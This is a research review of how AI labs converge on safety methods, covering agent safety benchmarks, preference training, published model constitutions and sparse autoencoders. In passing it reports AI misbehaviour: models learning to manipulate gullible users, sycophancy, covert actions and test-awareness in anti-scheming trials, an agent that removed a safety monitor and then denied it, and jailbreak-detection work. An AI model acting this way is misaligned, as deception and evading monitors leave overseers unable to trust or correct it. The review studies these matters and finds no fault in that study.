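Agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps, need their own safety tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four such tests on up to 22 models. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the best safety score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but it was among the easiest to hijack with instructions hidden in data it was given. Its good AgentHarm score could partly reflect a lack of skill, since the score doesn't separate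 a model that refuses from one that tries and fails.

Another of the tests, R-Judge, measures how well models identify unsafe actions in records of an agent's behavior. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of those and is right 53% of the time. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines these two rates, which gives the program 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

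Wang and colleagues also show that a small comparison can mislead. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to wrongly call harmless records unsafe on R-Judge. The correlation was strong (−0.64) with those seven models but practically zero with 18. A company that compared only a few rivals could design its training around a trade-off that doesn't exist.

Safety tests are numerous, but many are built alike. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 and finds that 79% score safety only as pass or fail, without considering how bad a failure would be. Of the 40 agent tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 use an artificial environment and 28 use fixed scoring rules.

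### Companies testing one another's models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models and published their findings. Arb Research includes the two reports in its lists of the companies' work.

An exchange like this makes the companies more alike, since both models have now faced both sets of tests, but it also exposes each model to more kinds of test. OpenAI's tests might reveal a weakness in Anthropic's model that Anthropic's own tests miss. This benefit depends on the two sets being different. If each company then adopted the other's tests and dropped some of its own, a second exchange would reveal less.

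Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that has one AI model probe another in simulated conversations while a third grades the results. A free tool like this lets universities and small companies run checks they couldn't afford to develop, and lets outsiders repeat a company's tests. But users who keep the same grading model share its blind spots. The finding that tests with AI judges tend to rank models alike gives some reason to worry about this, though those tests may also agree because free-form answers bring out different abilities from multiple choice.

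### What narrowing would look like

We could conclude that safety research had narrowed if the effective number of approaches fell from one period to the next by more than chance could explain, using the same companies, categories and rules for including papers. If we treat the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 as a random sample of the companies' work, the effective number for all of that work could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.4 to 5.5. A drop from 4.2 to 3.7 in the next 80 papers would therefore be very weak evidence of narrowing.

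Delaney and colleagues combine two and a half years into one set of figures, so their count can't show a trend. Strauss and colleagues give yearly figures, which show alignment and testing research growing at the companies while bias research faded. This looks like narrowing but may not be, because their alignment category also includes deception, power-seeking and models that cheat to get a reward. If companies started new research on all of these, the category would grow and appear to displace the others, even as the work inside it became more varied. The 2025 lists suggest that something like this happened.

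The companies' published safety research was concentrated, but the data don't show that it became more so. The widespread use of BBQ accuracy is better evidence of convergence, though there are also no earlier figures to show whether its use grew.

Paper counts may become less useful for judging whether copying narrows safety research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that several institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, possibly to keep ideas from competitors. OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the long reports that accompany new models, and both paper counts leave these out. System cards could help measure convergence on tests because they record which ones a company chose for each model. Safety research would be narrowing if companies' reports came to contain the same few tests year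 after year while other tests went unused, even if the companies' research papers stayed as varied.

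## Preference training at every major lab

Human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count of company safety papers, and all the major labs now use some form of preference training. Preference training is therefore a good case for examining whether copying leaves labs with the same method or with different versions of it.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer could reward the robot for something its sensors can measure, but the robot may then earn the reward without doing what the programmer wanted. The paper's solution was to learn the reward from people's judgements.

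"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes experiments in which programs learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learned to give the clips scores that matched these choices. The program learned by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, and the contractors then compared clips of its new behaviour.

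With a chatbot, raters compare answers to the same prompt. Labs usually connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, the chance is 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. To fit the reward model, researchers adjust it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people can make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This limits the predicted probability to 95%,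 however big the lead.

Adding 5 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, because only the differences matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measure. A high score means that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, but the answer may still be unsafe, since one answer wins the comparison even when both are dangerous.

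In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Labs usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to that answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23. Without the penalty, the chatbot may drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues used a different safeguard. They kept collecting comparisons during training to correct the reward model's mistakes.

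"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of its tasks, and that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of it. The researchers could check many of these results against the games' own scores, which they had hidden from the program, but there is no comparable score for whether a chatbot is safe.

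### From video games to a mass-market product

OpenAI researchers applied preference training to text in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. In 2022, three labs published work on using it for general assistants.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked answers from the model. People preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Preference training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

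At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues tested simple ways to align a language assistant in December 2021. Bai and colleagues followed in April 2022 with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and updated their models about once a week. Their larger models improved on most standard ability tests, so a lab did not have to give up capability to use the method.

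DeepMind introduced its assistant, Sparrow, in September 2022. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it and asked raters which answer they preferred and whether an answer broke a particular rule. People who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a close relative of InstructGPT, that November. Two months later, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot, released in 2023. By 2025, according to Arb Research, most of the industry was funding this kind of work.

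Rivals could see that preference training turned a language model into something people wanted to use, and that it brought some safety gains. On one test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though it showed no clear improvement on bias. But raters can only reward what they can judge, and nobody in 2022 could measure whether the method would keep a much stronger system safe, particularly one able to mislead its raters. Labs had good commercial reasons to adopt preference training whether or not it would.

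Christiano and colleagues presented the method partly in response to worries that AI systems would pursue the wrong objectives, so it began as safety research. Its value as a product feature then gave labs a reason to use it even if they had little interest in that question.

ChatGPT's success can't explain the first adoptions, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all published their work on assistants before ChatGPT came out.

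### Common descent

Labs can resemble each other because their founders or senior researchers once worked together, just as two species can share a trait inherited from a common ancestor.

The 2017 paper was a joint project between OpenAI, where Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked, and DeepMind, where Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked. Amodei also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on preference training for text. In 2021 he and the sixth author, Tom Brown, founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees. Anthropic's founders therefore already knew how to do preference training and didn't have to learn it by watching a competitor.

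Researchers kept moving between labs after that. Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and now leads alignment research at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Sparrow paper, had earlier worked on OpenAI's 2019 paper. Amelia Glaese, Sparrow's lead author, later joined OpenAI and co-wrote its paper on deliberative alignment, a later variant of the method.

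The three labs' choices in 2022 were thus far from independent, and treating them as three separate judgements in the method's favour partly counts the same people's opinion three times. Meta is a more likely example of payoff-biased copying, because it had no part in the 2017 paper and released its preference-trained chatbot after ChatGPT had shown what such a product could earn.

Shared origins explain why these labs started with the same method, but not why they kept it. Anthropic's founders could have dropped it if it had worked badly. Visible benefits probably influenced the decision to keep it, even at labs that had not copied it.

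### Changing the judge

Human comparisons cost money, and raters who check for harm have to read unpleasant material. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed a way to use fewer human comparisons. The model answers a prompt that invites harm, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites the answer. Researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then an AI judge compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train the reward model. The AI judge replaced human raters for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. The list of principles, or constitution, had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026).

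Anthropic called the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Google copied both the method and the name. In a 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues at Google compared similar models trained on human and AI judgements. Anthropic had not made this comparison, which other labs needed to decide whether to copy the method too. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time with human feedback and 71% with AI feedback. In conversations meant to test harmlessness, 76% of answers were harmless with human feedback and 88% with AI feedback.

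Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford removed a different part, the separate reward model, in 2023. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the Bradley–Terry formula so that the chatbot's own probabilities replace the reward model's scores. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 the following year.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2024, trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model receives a prompt along with the relevant safety rules and reasons about how they apply. An AI judge picks out the good examples, and OpenAI trains the model on them with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the rules. In a further round of training, a judge with access to the rules scores the model's answers. People write the rules but don't have to label any answers.

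| Method | Judge | What the judgements train |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | A reward model, which then trains the chatbot |
| Constitutional AI | People for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness | A reward model, which then trains the chatbot |
| RLAIF | AI | Usually a reward model, which then trains the chatbot |
| DPO | Usually people | The chatbot directly |
| Deliberative alignment | AI with written safety rules | The chatbot directly |

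In all five methods, the model produces answers, a person or an AI system judges them, and training makes the better ones more likely. None of the methods requires knowing how the model works internally. In the terms of the MATLAB contests, these are tweaks rather than leaps, although deliberative alignment is a fairly large tweak.

Copying did not make the labs' methods identical, but it is hard to say how much they vary. If all five methods were equally common and had nothing in common, the effective number of approaches would be 5. Leinster and Cobbold's adjustment for similarity lowers this to about 1.2 if every pair of methods has a similarity of 0.8, and to about 2.3 if the similarity is 0.3.

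### The limits researchers listed in 2023

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) collects the objections to the original method and separates problems that better practice might fix from those that would require something other than RLHF. The second group includes people's inability to reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, and the inability of one reward model to represent the values of people who disagree. It also includes the possibility that a model might behave badly in new situations even if every reward during training were correct.

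In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on the reactions of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users too much. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

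The newer variants have done better on some of these problems. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues used the method to discourage covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which itself reduced covert actions, so the rate in ordinary use may have fallen by less.

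OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then misbehave in a new situation. OpenAI considers deliberative alignment helpful but not a complete solution. In October 2026 the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The incident doesn't show which part of the agent's training was at fault.

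Arb Research lists several assumptions behind this family of methods, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model, which training can adjust. Methods that replace human raters with AI judges still depend on both assumptions.

### Published constitutions and specifications

Once AI judges worked from written principles, labs could copy the principles themselves. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. It also adopted nearly all of DeepMind's Sparrow rules. *Living constitutions* identifies two exceptions, the rules against seeming human and those on advice about sensitive subjects.

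Anthropic's use of DeepMind's Sparrow rules is one of the clearest cases of direct borrowing between labs, but visible success played little part in it. DeepMind had not turned Sparrow into a product. *Living constitutions* says Anthropic included the rules because they were a state-of-the-art answer to the harms that earlier research had identified. Anthropic seems to have valued the thinking behind the rules, or the reputation of the people who wrote them.

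OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. It sets out whose instructions a model should follow when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Users can change many defaults, such as the tone of an answer, but can't override the hard safety rules.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles in Claude's constitution with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have and why. The company thinks a model that understands the reasons will better handle situations the rules don't cover. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. Although the constitution had changed greatly since 2022, Anthropic still applied it partly by comparing answers.

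OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, so that they can debate how its models should behave, whereas Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) compares the Model Spec to case law because the Spec pairs principles with sample prompts and answers, and finds Claude's constitution more philosophical. Both documents urge caution with medical and legal advice, which McMullan and Frazier think may reflect fear of lawsuits or the demands of selling a useful product.

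Other companies were slow to follow. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* found no detailed specification from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or three Chinese developers. In August 2026, McMullan and Frazier still counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as publishers of one. Publishing a specification brings no obvious gain in test scores or sales, which may be why the practice spread much more slowly than preference training. Companies may also train on documents they keep private.

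In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct that is to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft spent five or six months writing it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), although it could have copied the text of Anthropic or OpenAI, which had both given up their copyright. Microsoft adopted the practice of training on a public document but disagreed with Anthropic, the company best known for it, about the status of AI. Anthropic is deeply uncertain whether Claude could have moral status, while Microsoft declares that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare.

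OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A short Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), described this as an echo of Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz disagreed after comparing the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz argued that the order of authority was essentially the same, and that OpenAI still relied on principles and rules of action and had cut or reduced passages about loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz thought the contrast with Claude's constitution might even have grown. This comparison is better evidence than the resemblance described in the news report because it rests on the wording of the two versions.

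The models may be more alike than the documents. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a member of OpenAI's alignment team describes giving ChatGPT and Claude the same prompts during a lecture. The answers were more similar than different, although only ChatGPT would make fun of a short, balding computer science professor. A few prompts are weak evidence, and one commenter warned against playing down the differences. The OpenAI researcher was glad that the companies were not taking exactly the same approach.

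Another commenter expected leading models to become very similar over time. If a lab solved part of the alignment problem in a way that also made its models more useful, other labs would quickly adopt the solution. If the solution made models slightly worse, labs would face strong pressure to leave it to safety researchers. The OpenAI researcher thought this conclusion was too strong to apply to all companies and all future models. But it fits preference training, which other labs widely adopted after it had produced a successful product.

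## Sparse autoencoders: fast adoption and partial retreat

Labs had a commercial reason to keep using preference training, but sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpretability research, brought in no comparable income. The same companies adopted sparse autoencoders within about a year of the first results, and Google DeepMind cut back its work on them a few months later.

### Neurons with several jobs

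A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers first hoped to interpret these one neuron at a time, by finding which inputs made each neuron respond, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

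The leading explanation was superposition. A model has to encode more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns. The overlapping patterns rarely interfere with each other as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these patterns. It takes a list of activations, x, works out how strongly each of a large number of features is present, and then tries to rebuild x from the features alone. If f₁ to fₙ are the strengths of the features (never below zero) and x̂ is the rebuilt list, training in the original version minimises

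‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. Suppose the network can rebuild some activations with six features of total strength 6 and an error of 0.2, or with three features of total strength 4 and an error of 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.8 and 0.9, so training favours six features. If λ is 0.2, the losses are 1.4 and 1.3, so training favours three.

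Although the formula has no term for meaning, researchers hoped that a network forced to use few features at a time would find the concepts the model itself uses. Cats and cars, for example, would each get their own feature.

### Two papers in three weeks

On 15 September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who mostly worked outside the big labs, posted a paper that applied sparse autoencoders to small open language models. On 4 October Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues split the 512 neurons of a tiny model into more than 4,000 features. A rater scored neurons and features out of 14 for how easy they were to interpret. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

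Neither team could have copied the other's experiments in nineteen days, but the two had a common starting point. A 2022 Anthropic paper on superposition had discussed this kind of decomposition as a remedy. That December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues released early experiments with sparse autoencoders, and Sharkey then co-wrote the Cunningham paper. The underlying technique, dictionary learning, is older, and Kantamneni and Engels (2025) cite uses of it on language from 2018 and 2021.

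The two papers were therefore developed separately from a shared idea and, like the labs' first choices of preference training, were not fully independent judgements. The teams also soon overlapped. Cunningham co-wrote Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit tracing, a later method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested that method on a case with a known answer.

### Adoption in 2024

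In May 2024 Anthropic reported that it had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and pictures. When researchers increased its activation, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation, and Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day.

OpenAI announced a similar result a few weeks later, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time. Leo Gao and colleagues found 16 million features in GPT-4. They dropped the penalty and instead kept only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

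Google DeepMind published two variants of its own that year. It then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% of the computing power that Google had used to train the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an amount few universities could have afforded.

OpenAI published its result too soon after Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet result to have copied it, but *Towards Monosemanticity* had come out eight months earlier, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to take up the method. The evidence of copying is more direct for Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explain that they took up the method because it might give them a readable version of any activation, and they measure their early progress from the date of Anthropic's paper. Nanda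 had worked at Anthropic before moving to Google DeepMind, so copying and common descent are hard to separate here too.

All three labs had reason to be impressed, because the features were far easier to interpret than neurons, the method worked on large models, and the bridge demonstration got a lot of attention. But none of this showed that sparse autoencoders could make a model safer.

### Scores without an answer key

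Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to compare with the features a sparse autoencoder finds. Researchers in 2024 mostly judged a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilt the model's activations with a given number of active features. A new design counted as progress if it reduced either the error or the number of active features without increasing the other.

Researchers often measured how well an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations by replacing the originals with the rebuilt ones and reporting the share of the model's performance that remained. If a model has a prediction error of 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations deleted and 2.4 with the rebuilt ones, the autoencoder has recovered 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95%. But the remaining 0.4 can be as large as the gap between a strong language model and a much weaker one.

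*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made it perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Gao mostly agreed and said the usual measure gave misleadingly big numbers. Nanda thought the field didn't know how to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

The other main test was whether the features made sense. Researchers had a language model read passages that activated a feature, describe the feature, and then use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new passages. Averaging the scores over all the features can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case, an autoencoder in which a small group of uninterpretable features does nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would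 still be excellent, because most of its features each detect one particular pair of words.

Later work confirmed that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data made from features the researchers had chosen. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

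Nanda and colleagues regret relying on these measures. They think they learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what they wanted, because they couldn't tell from a lower error whether it was useful. Labs that compared designs by reconstruction error were in much the same position as Louis and Dubova's simulated scientists, who copied theories that fitted the data they had.

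### Harmful prompts and a simpler detector

Criticism grew in early 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out flaws in sparse autoencoders. One known flaw is feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that begin with L might fail to activate on "lion" because a separate lion feature has taken over that case.

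In March, Smith and colleagues published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They reasoned that if the method could ever help with hard problems, such as noticing that a model is deceiving people, it should already do something simpler tools could not. Their task, which had clear answers, was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user has disguised the request with a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training).

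The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts were hard to classify because they contained a harmful request but only asked the model to put it in capital letters, so the correct label was "harmless".

The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For the other detectors, Smith and colleagues replaced the raw activations with one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected these detectors to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

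They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The linear probe reached 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new prompts. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

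Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations that an autoencoder had reconstructed. It scored less than 0.002 below a probe trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on new ones. On the new prompts, it would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that the probe needed, and the loss would have been barely noticeable in a test on familiar data.

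The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the training data. A feature that was very good at separating the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, because only the harmless training prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues from the data. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

One failed task would not have changed their plans, but other teams were getting similar results. At MIT, Kantamneni and Engels tested detectors under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared when they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare with. Smith and colleagues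 cite further disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. A team at Anthropic did find a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting requests related to biological misuse.

Google DeepMind's team then deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. The researchers planned to keep using the tool and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on its main problems. They also speculated that the whole field had over-invested, reasoning that so much effort had made sense only if the method might transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely.

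### Two labs change strategy

By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues had widened this into a new strategy. They stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead chose problems that matter for safety, set a measurable task for each, and tried the simplest methods first. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda now considered its most ambitious vision probably dead.

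Their main example came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best version of the direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

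Nanda and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them to uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of these tools, in the same month as the new strategy.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models had become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people could learn less from reading it. Claude and other systems had also misbehaved in ways that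 needed investigation, including cyberattacks on real targets. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

Lindsey's reasons are about the team's overall goal and don't single out sparse autoencoders. Six months earlier, researchers in an Anthropic programme had developed a version of them that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

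### The case for continuing

Some researchers think the labs have drawn too strong a conclusion from the negative results. Smith and colleagues themselves admit that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They mention Matryoshka autoencoders, which greatly reduced feature absorption with a fairly small change to the training formula. Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders beat other methods at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

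It is also unclear whether the harmful-intent task was fair, because "harmful intent" may be a loose human category rather than a concept the model uses. If so, even a perfect sparse autoencoder would need many features to capture it, and a linear probe trained on labelled examples would have an advantage. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility but think a method that can't isolate such an important category has a practical problem either way.

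Gao defended the larger ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written in a personal capacity while at OpenAI. Gao argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will keep working on future systems. Gao didn't call for a return to ordinary sparse autoencoders. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes a different approach, training models that are easier to interpret from the start. Gao reports that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels were enough to explain some simple behaviours, while a well-known 2022 explanation of a similarly complex behaviour needed over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each.

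Others object to how the new strategy judges research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple alternatives on a test, the surviving methods will be those that pass tests, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that part of the field should do open-ended research, but expect too many people to choose it because it is more enjoyable.

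In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons in early image models, which came mostly from faults in the models' design. The best-known example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, and Cammarata knows of no second one. In early checks of a modern language model, about 90% of neuron responses served one main function and only 2–4% were not yet understood.

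Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. If the hypothesis holds up, several labs spent years trying to solve a problem that was much smaller than they believed. They had inherited that belief along with the method, and they could not have discovered the mistake by comparing one autoencoder design with another.

### Variety after the retreat

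Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published, which is quick compared with the decades that neural networks spent in and out of fashion. Moving away from the method was easier than it would be with preference training, because no product depended on it. The researchers could also test it on a task with known answers and compare it with a rival method that took little compute. Free tools like Gemma Scope let people outside the companies run their own tests. Labs can evidently retreat from a method they copied when negative results are as visible as the early success. They may have to wait much longer for such results on methods meant to control systems that don't exist yet.

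Many people stayed with the older goal of taking models apart to see how they function. In *Reverse engineering*, part of its 2025 review, Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on this, a count that covers more than sparse autoencoders.

The retreat seems at first to have made the labs' approaches more varied. In late 2025 OpenAI was training models to be interpretable, Google DeepMind had turned to practical tasks, and Anthropic was still working on a full account of a model's mechanisms. A commenter on Gao's post was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken complementary approaches and hoped people would diversify.

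A year later, Anthropic's priorities had moved closer to Google DeepMind's. Copying may have contributed, but the influence went both ways, since Nanda and colleagues had built their case partly on Lindsey's work and thanked Lindsey for comments. Both companies also saw models begin to show the kinds of misbehaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted. The two MIT researchers who found no consistent benefit from sparse autoencoders had also moved to the labs, Engels to Google DeepMind and Subhash Kantamneni to Anthropic.

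The two labs now mainly share a standard for choosing projects, that research should produce useful results fairly soon. This standard leaves room for many methods and could increase variety by letting cheap tools compete with fashionable ones, but it works against ideas that need a decade to mature. Neural machine translation, for example, would have failed to meet it for most of its early history.

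Natural language autoencoders may be the next method that AI labs widely share. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations encoded the belief that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. By December 2026, according to Lindsey, Anthropic regularly used monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

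Like a sparse autoencoder, this tool learns by reducing reconstruction error, and nothing in its training directly rewards true explanations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on a practical task, which was a stronger test than most sparse autoencoders faced in 2024. AI agents with the tool were better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

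Anthropic also introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, a way to read the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. Refinements soon followed, including an improved version that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. It builds on another refinement, the R-lens, and they have released their code. The wave of work on sparse autoencoders also began with small improvements to a new Anthropic method and free tools for everyone else. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also move most of their interpretability researchers to these tools, the field will have replaced one common approach with another.

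## Safety frameworks and the shared stance on models' written reasoning

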